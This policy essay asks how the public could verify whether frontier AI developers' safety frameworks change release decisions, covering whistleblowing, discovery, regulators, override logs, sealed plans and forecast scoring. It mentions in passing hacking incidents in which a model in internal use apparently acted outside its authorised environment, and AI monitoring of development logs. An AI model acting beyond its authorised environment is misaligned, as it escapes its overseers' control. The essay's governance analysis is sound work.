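Google publishes its general code of conduct but keeps several more specific policies internal. Its answers to a survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), are the main public description of Google DeepMind's whistleblowing arrangements. The company said its policy covers breaches of its safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, and that the people who run its reporting channel can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. xAI said its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. These are the companies'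 own descriptions, and they don't show how often anyone has used the channels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the channel cover breaches of the framework? | Yes, this is its purpose | Yes, usually as a safety concern | Yes, by its own account |
| How does the company handle a report? | It investigates and documents its findings | Compliance reviews it; intentional violations get an investigation | It says it can investigate independently |
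| What reaches the board? | Quarterly updates on all reports | Concerns that Compliance or others choose to escalate | No published rule |
| What becomes public? | Possibly a notice about a serious confirmed breach | No commitment to publish | No published rule |

### Whistleblower law

California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the bill's own requirements. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

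The special protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers would usually qualify, but product managers and finance directors, who are the most likely to know what the company had planned to do, might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a legal violation.

A breach of the RSP does not automatically violate Senate Bill 53 either, because Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document. An employee who saw Anthropic ignore a clause that appears only in the RSP would also need to show a serious danger or that some other legal duty applied.

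In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including former employees, contractors and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has covered reports about violations of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months. People can also report directly to the authorities. According to OpenAI, the law protects disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

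The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The worry has some basis, since a useful report about a release would often include commercial plans. But the Californian and European laws mainly protect people who reveal violations or dangers. An employee who leaked documents to show that her company had followed its framework at great cost would reveal neither, so she would have no obvious claim to protection and might lose her job.

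### Why the channels miss successful overrides

Suppose a developer has ten disputes in a year over whether a launch meets its framework. The safety team wins nine, and the company launches the tenth model in breach of a clause. The reporting channel might record the tenth case but would contain nothing about the other nine, because they involved no violation to report. An outsider who saw only these reports would conclude that the framework had failed once, and would not learn that it had changed nine decisions.

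A year without reports is just as hard to interpret. Staff may have followed every rule, or they may have been afraid to complain or unaware of the reporting channel. Many would ask a question in the company's chat instead of filing a report.

Fear of retaliation is plausible. AIWI, citing the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because most people start there anyway. In 2021, about 75% of those whose reports to the SEC succeeded had first gone to their employers. The two figures describe different groups, so they can't be used to calculate a risk, but they would give a cautious employee a reason to hesitate.

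Outside rewards may also draw reports away from internal channels. The US Justice Department pays awards to people who report certain corporate crimes, and the law firm Debevoise warns in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the programme may make it harder for companies to persuade employees to report internally. A fall in internal reports could therefore mean that employees are reporting to prosecutors instead.

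AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation, and how satisfied reporters are with the process. As of December 2025, no frontier AI company did this regularly, although AIWI notes that Anthropic had informally given some information about usage in a review with METR. Senate Bill 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, combined figures on employees' reports each year from 2027. These figures would help readers judge whether people use and trust the channels, but the violations and dangers reported would still be allegations.

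A company could add a category to the same system for cases in which the framework changed a plan. Anyone involved could file a report, including an overruled manager. Each report would include the clause invoked, the original plan, and what the company did instead. The recipient would check the original plan before accepting the report, since safety staff might otherwise claim credit for routine delays. Anthropic already sends its board quarterly updates on suspected breaches and could add these cases to them. It could then publish the yearly total and the number that delayed a release by more than, say, a week.

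Commercial staff might have little reason to fill in the form. Anthropic could require it before closing any dispute that reaches the Responsible Scaling Officer, so that the count wouldn't depend on voluntary reports. Even a total of zero would then be informative, especially in a year with several major releases.

### Court discovery and OpenAI's deployment safety board

In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can produce messages that people wrote before anyone knew they would matter. It can also make companies more careful about what they write down. But the requests have to relate to the legal claims, and judges often allow companies to keep commercial documents confidential.

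The most informative example so far involves a release check that predates safety frameworks. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that some had, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

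Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the Indian test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. She also reported that Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

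The third episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the exchange in a collection of complaints about Altman that he sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman that November.

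In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that most of its screenshots had come from Murati. The testimony doesn't establish whether Altman misled anyone about the safety review.

OpenAI did not publish its Preparedness Framework until December 2023, so these episodes can't show whether that framework worked. They show that a company can have a release check and still let products bypass it. If Hagey's account of GPT-4 Turbo is accurate, someone apparently found the review inconvenient enough to want to avoid it, which is weak evidence that the review sometimes had an effect. We don't know what happened to the two enhancements that the safety board had not approved. If OpenAI held them back until the board had reviewed them, the episode would include a successful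 override as well as a misleading statement.

### Regulators and Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony without first filing a lawsuit. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies. It was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

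The FTC will probably learn more about whether a company kept its promises than about whether those promises changed its decisions. To show that a company deceived its customers, the FTC would compare what the company promised with what it did. It wouldn't have to establish whether the company would have acted differently without the promise. The files might still contain launch plans and arguments over safeguards, and executives under oath could explain them. But the FTC generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, so the public may see it only if the case reaches court, and perhaps only part of it even then.

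Members of Congress have mostly relied on letters, which companies can answer selectively. In 2024 several wrote to OpenAI after reports that it had restricted what departing staff could say. Senator Grassley, a Republican, was concerned that its agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators. A letter released by Senator Schatz's office included questions about how employees could raise safety concerns and what happened when they did. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about whistleblower protections and safeguards against conflicts of interest. These questions were mainly about procedures, which a company can describe without discussing any particular release.

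In August 2026 Casar asked Anthropic for more specific evidence about the three hacking incidents it had disclosed in July. According to his follow-up letter in September, the company withheld the logs he had requested and did not fully answer most of his questions. It had not told him how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, or which rules determined when staff had to report an incident to their leaders. Casar set a deadline of 15 September for full answers, but a letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so a committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel Anthropic to answer.

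Casar also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing the incidents. A company can answer that question about future decisions with a promise. To learn whether a framework has already made a difference, a committee could ask for a list of every release in the past two years whose date, safeguards or group of users changed after someone cited the framework, along with the last plan before each change.

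## Internal logs and go/no-go records

Much of the material a committee might request is already in the companies' files. Safety frameworks require staff to assess a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, and someone then decides whether to go ahead. A go/no-go record is the document in which named people approve, refuse or attach conditions to a training run or release. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require anyone to write down what the company had planned before the review, so an outsider with full access to the records could learn who approved a release and still not know whether the framework had changed the company's plans.

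### Records that frameworks already generate

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on each covered model before release and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

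OpenAI's leaders don't have to follow the group's recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the go/no-go decision and can make it without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, the company publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation. If the chief executive overruled the group, an employee could find out by asking for the summary, while the public might see only the company's reasons for going ahead.

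At Anthropic, experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the colleagues' comments along with the approved report. Those comments are the closest thing to a record of dissent in Anthropic's process. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model, and its policy doesn't specify what the Responsible Scaling Officer must write down when he approves a particular training run or release. But if Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

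Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated research. At that threshold, the company promises to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Investigators could use these logs to establish when a training run stopped and who stopped it, but they would probably also need staff messages about the decision to learn why.

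Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an unnamed "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal deployment. For a model past one of the main thresholds, this body also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google (2026) names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google DeepMind checks its framework about once a year, using sources such as a "record of adherence", but doesn't describe what that record contains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the framework's governance section thin.

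| Record | Public | Board | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Redacted version | Full report, comments and decisions | Full version for at least 200 people |
| Anthropic officer's approval of one release | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Main results, for major releases | On request | Summary of test results on request |
| OpenAI advisory group's recommendation | No commitment | On request | Summary on request |
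| OpenAI leadership's decision | Reasons, for major releases | Can review and reverse it | No separate rule |
| Google DeepMind's approval of remaining risk | No commitment | No rule for single releases | The governance function |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only published text, so some companies may keep better records than their frameworks suggest.

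### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI published something close to a go/no-go record in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown that summer to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest level in the company's framework.

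On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical abilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The existing rule had covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold for critical abilities.

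This is better evidence of a framework's influence than most announcements, because OpenAI gave a date, a threshold and a requirement that followed from it. The attack on Hugging Face would explain a general tightening of security, but it doesn't by itself explain an extra rule for Astra after 7 August. OpenAI might still have added the rule without a framework, since Astra's test results would have given anyone reason to worry.

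The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards, but OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its strictest security rules. It may have decided that a model that only *might* be Critical didn't trigger the clause, or that the new rules satisfied it. The internal file should record the reason. It might also contain the original August schedule for Astra, the advisory group's recommendation, and any argument for stopping altogether, none of which OpenAI included in its post.

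### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

| Duty | Senate Bill 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Write down | How the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Why the risks of a model are acceptable, what would undermine that judgment, and how the company decided to proceed |
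| Keep | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, for at least ten years after release; a record of key decisions about risk |
| Publish | The framework; a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments; reasons for material changes to the framework, within 30 days | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
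| Submit | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, by default every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The framework and a report on each model, to the EU's AI Office |
| Record the rejected alternative | Not required | Not expressly required |

The Code comes closer to requiring a useful record. A company must tell the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had input, and must keep track of its "key decisions" on risk. It could comply by recording only the option it chose, though a conscientious company might also include the option it rejected.

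OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail, which closely follows the Code. The framework doesn't mention documenting earlier plans.

One company might plan to release a model with weak filters and add strong ones after a reviewer cites its framework, while another might have planned strong filters from the start. Both could submit the same justification because both end up with strong filters. A regulator can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable without knowing how each company decided on its filters, but anyone asking whether the framework made a difference needs that history.

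California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to document compliance, but it may also make them reluctant to record that an executive wanted to ignore a clause. In *Pacing model development*, OpenAI says it wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such monitoring would produce more records of model behavior, but these might not show what executives had planned.

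### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

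During a conference call, NASA managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to reverse the recommendation. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed statement in favour of launching. The statement included the fact that cold would harden the seals and make them slower to close, but omitted Thiokol's original recommendation and its engineers' continuing objections.

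The presidential commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the evening from testimony, notes, and the charts Thiokol had sent to NASA. Its 1986 report found that the officials who made the final launch decision had not known about the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in 1985 and then waived it flight after flight. Among other changes, it recommended that NASA set a policy for imposing and removing such constraints and record the main meetings before a launch.

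This suggests that AI developers should keep the first recommendation as well as the last, since anyone who had only the signed fax would have thought that Thiokol simply supported the launch. Companies should also let objections reach the decision-maker without passing through managers who disagree with them. They should count waivers, too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal. If she is right, documenting each waiver properly would not have been enough, because the problem was visible only across the whole series of waivers.

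The comparison is weaker in other respects. Challenger's destruction was public and led to an investigation with extraordinary access, whereas a reckless AI release might cause no visible harm, or harm that nobody can trace to it. Thiokol's engineers also failed to stop the launch. If they had succeeded, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, no commission would have investigated the delay, and the best evidence that a safety recommendation had worked might have stayed in internal files. AI developers can't rely on later investigators to reconstruct the cases where safety recommendations worked, so they need to record them at the time.

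### An override log

An override log would be a running list of go/no-go decisions, each with its original plan. The fields below cover the elements of a persuasive record described earlier. Different people should fill them in so that no one writes the whole record alone.

| Field | What to enter | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the team filed its plan, the review began and the company decided | Keeper of the log |
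| Decision | The model, and the proposed training run, release or internal use | Product or research team |
| Business plan before review | Launch date, users, safeguards and expected revenue, with links to bookings or contracts | Product or research team |
| Clause invoked | Exact wording and framework version, or "none" | Reviewers |
| Recommendation | The first written recommendation and every later version | Reviewers |
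| Dissent | Objections from either side, with reasons | Anyone involved |
| Final decision | What the company will do, and why it departs from the recommendation if it does | The person who decides |
| Cost | Days, revenue, computing power and staff time, first estimated and later actual | Finance staff |
| Exceptions granted | Who is exempt, from what, and until when | The person who decides |

The product team should file its plan before it hears from the reviewers. Afterwards, it could be tempted to describe the reviewers' requests as its own ideas or to exaggerate what it gave up. Staff should correct an entry by adding to it, leaving the old text in place.

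The log should include every decision that the framework covers, whether or not anyone disagreed. It should also include decisions to resume something that was paused. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company had paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new monitoring. The pause and the restoration would be separate entries, and the second might be more informative because the company would have to explain what had improved enough to justify restoring access.

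Here are two entries from an imaginary developer. The framework changed the plan in the first entry and only confirmed the plan in the second.

| Field | Invented entry 1: changed plan | Invented entry 2: confirmed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Plan 1 February 2027; review 8 February; decision 12 February | Plan 5 April 2027; review 12 April; decision 13 April |
| Decision | Release Alder, a general model, in the company's app and to outside software developers | Release Birch, a coding model |
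| Business plan before review | Both releases on 3 March; biology filters only in the app; $25 million in sales to software developers by mid-April | 200 business customers on 5 May and everyone else in July, because the company lacks servers until then |
| Clause invoked | Version 2.3, clause 4.2: filters on every public route to a model past the biology threshold | Version 2.3, clause 5.1: staged release for models past the hacking threshold |
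| Recommendation | Release in the app; delay access for software developers until the filters cover it | Approve the plan |
| Dissent | Head of product: monitoring is enough, and a competitor sells a similar model without filters. One reviewer: delay the app too | None |
| Final decision | Follow the recommendation; software developers get access on 14 April | Approve the plan |
| Cost | 42 days; up to $25 million in sales lost or postponed; 12 engineers for six weeks | Three days of reviewers' time; no delay |
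| Exceptions granted | Five vetted laboratories get unfiltered access from 10 March to 30 June, with logging | None |

The first entry is strong evidence that the clause changed the release, because the original plan had no filters for software developers and the head of product argued against adding them. The main doubt is whether the chief executive would have insisted on filters anyway. She could address this under "final decision" by writing whether the head of product's argument would have persuaded her without the clause.

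Without the second entry, a truthful announcement could mislead readers. The company could tell the press that it was releasing Birch in stages, as its framework requires, but only someone who had seen the log would know that a shortage of servers had already made a staged release necessary.

Keeping the log could take little work, since most of the information already exists in launch plans, review files and messages. A model could draft the entries, and the people involved could correct them. Mythos 5 did something similar when it found an unreported dispute in Anthropic's internal messages. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the log was accurate.

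### Totals that a company could publish

Companies will rarely publish entries like these because they contain sales forecasts and details of unfinished safeguards. They could publish yearly totals instead. The figures here are invented too.

| Total | Example for one year | How a company could game it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 24 | Split one launch into several decisions, or leave out internal deployments | Define in advance what counts as a decision |
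| Conditions attached | 11, on 7 decisions | Attach conditions that the plan already meets | Count only conditions that change the filed plan |
| Delays | 57 days, across 3 decisions | File unrealistically early launch dates | Take dates from contracts and computing bookings |
| Waivers | 4, of which 3 concern the same clause | Amend the clause, or interpret it so loosely that nobody needs a waiver | Report amendments and new interpretations made while a decision was pending |
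| Recommendations overruled | 2 | Have reviewers withdraw or soften a recommendation before it counts | Count from the first written version |

Inflated plans may be the hardest problem. A product manager who wants to give 500 customers early access could ask for 5,000, expecting the reviewers to cut the number. If they cut it to 500, she would get what she wanted, the reviewers could report a large cut, and the company would appear to have made a sacrifice. Nobody would need to conspire, because people often ask for more than they expect to get when they expect to bargain.

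A company could make this less rewarding by also publishing how late launches are when reviewers attach no conditions. If those launches are 30 days late on average, and launches with conditions are 42 days late, the framework may account for only about 12 days of the delay. This comparison is rough, since reviewers probably attach conditions to more complicated launches, which would be later anyway.

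A company can easily avoid waivers if its rules are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. A company with such a framework could report no waivers for years. Google DeepMind's framework lets the governance function skip the full assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A count of waivers might omit these cases because the framework permits them, so the company should report them separately.

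A low number of overruled recommendations could mean that leaders respect the reviewers or that the reviewers ask for little. OpenAI tells its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, but members who follow it closely may stop proposing anything the chief executive is likely to refuse. The total is therefore more informative alongside the number of conditions. Few overruled recommendations and many real changes to plans would suggest influence. Low numbers of both would suggest either that the reviewers were timid or that the plans already met the framework.

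These totals reveal less than individual entries, but they aren't completely safe to publish. If a company releases only three models a year, competitors could easily work out which one the reviewers had delayed by 42 days. The company could report delays in bands, such as under a week, one to four weeks, and longer, and publish them only after the models are on sale. It should also withhold details of security waivers until it has closed the gaps, since a list of open gaps would help an attacker.

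## Forecasts, release plans and framework versions dated in advance

An override log is useful only if it records the original plan accurately, and a product manager who describes that plan after the dispute may misremember it. Pre-registration means recording a forecast or plan before anyone knows the outcome, with a date and in a form that nobody can alter. Readers can then compare the plan with what the company did, without relying on the manager's memory. No frontier developer appears to do this for its release plans, but Anthropic publishes dated safety goals and keeps old versions of its framework online.

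### What to record

| Record | What it establishes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | When the developer expected a model to cross a threshold | 70% chance that the next model crosses the biology threshold |
| Release plan | What the developer would have shipped, when, and with which safeguards | All customers on 1 March, without biology classifiers |
| Framework text in force | What the rules required on that day | Version number and exact clause |

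Outsiders have most of these records for Anthropic's ASL-3 activation in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that when Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need stronger protection. That was a forecast without a probability. The policy's text is public, as are the "non-binding" descriptions of planned safeguards that Anthropic published in October 2024. But nobody outside the company has a release plan for Claude Opus 4 from that winter. The public record therefore shows that Anthropic expected to need the safeguards and built them, but not what it would otherwise have shipped.

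### Sealing a plan

A developer could fill that gap in five steps:

1. Before staff test a model for dangerous abilities, the product team writes down the launch date, the intended users, the safeguards and the expected revenue. The safety team adds its forecast of the test results and a copy of the framework.
2. The company deposits the file with an outsider, such as an auditor or a law firm, or publishes the file's cryptographic hash.
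3. Staff run the tests, and the company makes its decision as usual.
4. After the launch, someone who worked on neither the plan nor the safety review opens the file and lists every difference between the plan and the release.
5. The people who made each change explain why, and the reviewer checks their explanations against messages from the time.

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is, and changing a single comma produces a different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make a second file with the same code. A company can therefore post the code in January without revealing its plans, then publish the file in June so that anyone can check that it matches. The company should add random text to the file before computing the code, because otherwise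 a competitor that guessed the wording could try every plausible launch date until the codes matched.

A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the company's only plan. A company could post hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that made its sacrifice look largest. An outside depositary could prevent this by accepting one plan per model and publishing a list of the plans it holds. It wouldn't have to read them, so the company could deposit encrypted copies.

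### An example

Suppose an imaginary developer seals its plan for a model called Cedar on 11 January 2027 and opens it after the launch.

| | Sealed plan | What happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 1 March | 9 April | 39 days |
| Biology classifiers | None | On all public access | Added |
| Identity checks for software developers | None | Required | Added |
| Limits on data leaving the servers | In place at launch | In place at launch | None |

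The framework may not explain all of this. The developer's last six launches needed no changes under the framework and were still 11 days late on average, which leaves 28 days that the framework might explain. A new law required the identity checks from 1 April, so they can't be attributed to the framework either.

Even without a framework, the developer might have changed its plan and added some protection after seeing the same alarming test results. The sealed file should therefore include a second plan, in which the head of product writes what she would do if Cedar turned out to be dangerous and no framework clause applied. Suppose she wrote that she would spend two weeks adding monitoring and launch on 15 March without classifiers. If that launch had slipped by the usual 11 days, Cedar would have come out on 26 March. The framework then accounts for 14 days of delay, plus the classifiers.

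The 14 days are a rough estimate. If the earlier launches were between 2 and 25 days late, the framework could account for anywhere from 0 to 23 days of the delay. The classifiers are firmer evidence of the framework's effect, because ordinary delays don't result in added safeguards.

Like a count of overrides, this method misses the framework's effect if the product team has already planned around the framework. If the team had scheduled Cedar for April with classifiers from the start, the measured effect would have been zero. The best time to seal plans may therefore be just before a company adopts or tightens a clause.

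It also fails if people write the plan for show. A team that wants credit for caution could propose an early date and weak safeguards. A company worried about its image might list safeguards it hasn't decided to build, which would hide a real effect. Contracts, computing bookings and the team's forecasting record can help check such plans.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard measure of how accurate someone's probabilities are:

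Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are two teams' invented forecasts for Cedar.

| Question | Safety team | Product team | Outcome | Safety team's score | Product team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cedar cross the biology threshold? | 70% | 25% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.56 |
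| Will Cedar cross the hacking threshold? | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Will Cedar launch by 15 March? | 40% | 90% | No | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but a worse 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, so a company would need to score dozens.

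To find out whether a product team exaggerates its plans, the company should score the team's forecasts only for launches that the framework didn't affect. A team that gives every launch date a 90% chance but meets only half of them scores 0.41, worse than if it had said 50% each time. These scores wouldn't reveal a team that exaggerates only when it expects a dispute.

AI models, which have no stake in the launch date, could provide a second forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model scored 0.102 in October 2025, compared with about 0.085 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). The institute adjusts these scores for difficulty, and its questions differ from those a developer would ask, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a developer could achieve.

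### Why thresholds are hard to forecast

Anthropic's first safety policy depended on a capability forecast. It called for tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away from a dangerous threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both makes it nine times larger. If it grew ninefold a year, the sixfold buffer would give about ten months' notice. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the notice would shrink to about five months.

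In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The second version of the policy replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. If a developer can't tell how far its model is from a threshold, its forecast of when the next model will cross that threshold should have wide margins.

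Forecasts also need a fixed definition of the event. Anthropic used three versions of its threshold for automated AI research in 2026. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April the company specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, and said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A February prediction that a model would cross the threshold by December could be right under one version and wrong under another. A sealed forecast should therefore include the definition and name the person who will judge the outcome.

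Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86 on that question. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This mildly supports asking developers to forecast their own models.

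Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Safety frameworks cover hacking, so forecasts of the abilities that matter for them may be less accurate than forecasts of mathematics. A developer surprised by a model's abilities will probably change its plans with or without a framework, which is another reason to seal the second plan.

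### Anthropic's Roadmap goals

Anthropic's public safety goals are a partial form of pre-registration. The company publishes each goal with a target date and usually a level of confidence, then grades itself. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the original wording. The table lists the goals from the first Roadmap (19 February 2026) that Anthropic has since closed.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's grade |
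|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Completed by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate; high for some parts | Retired 19 October, with some parts less extensive than intended |
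| Find jailbreaks better than the public reward programme does | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October |

The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge the result. It would report whether its own findings were more substantial in aggregate than those of the people competing for rewards. Anthropic then built an automated system and compared its results with human submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks to months. The published comparison leaves one doubt because it uses the best single submission, whereas the goal concerned participants' collective ability, and a crowd may find a wider variety of jailbreaks.

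Readers can also use the archive to check small changes. In July Anthropic moved a deadline in the main text from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. The May version already gave 30 September, which supports that explanation over a quiet extension. Other dates are less clear, and a reader can't tell from "by 8 July" whether Anthropic met a target of 1 July.

Words such as "moderate" also make the goals hard to score. If high confidence means 90% and moderate means 60%, the four goals with a stated confidence have an average Brier score of about 0.14 if the retired goal counts as a failure and 0.09 if it counts as a success. Anthropic could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing probabilities and saying in advance what would count as partial success.

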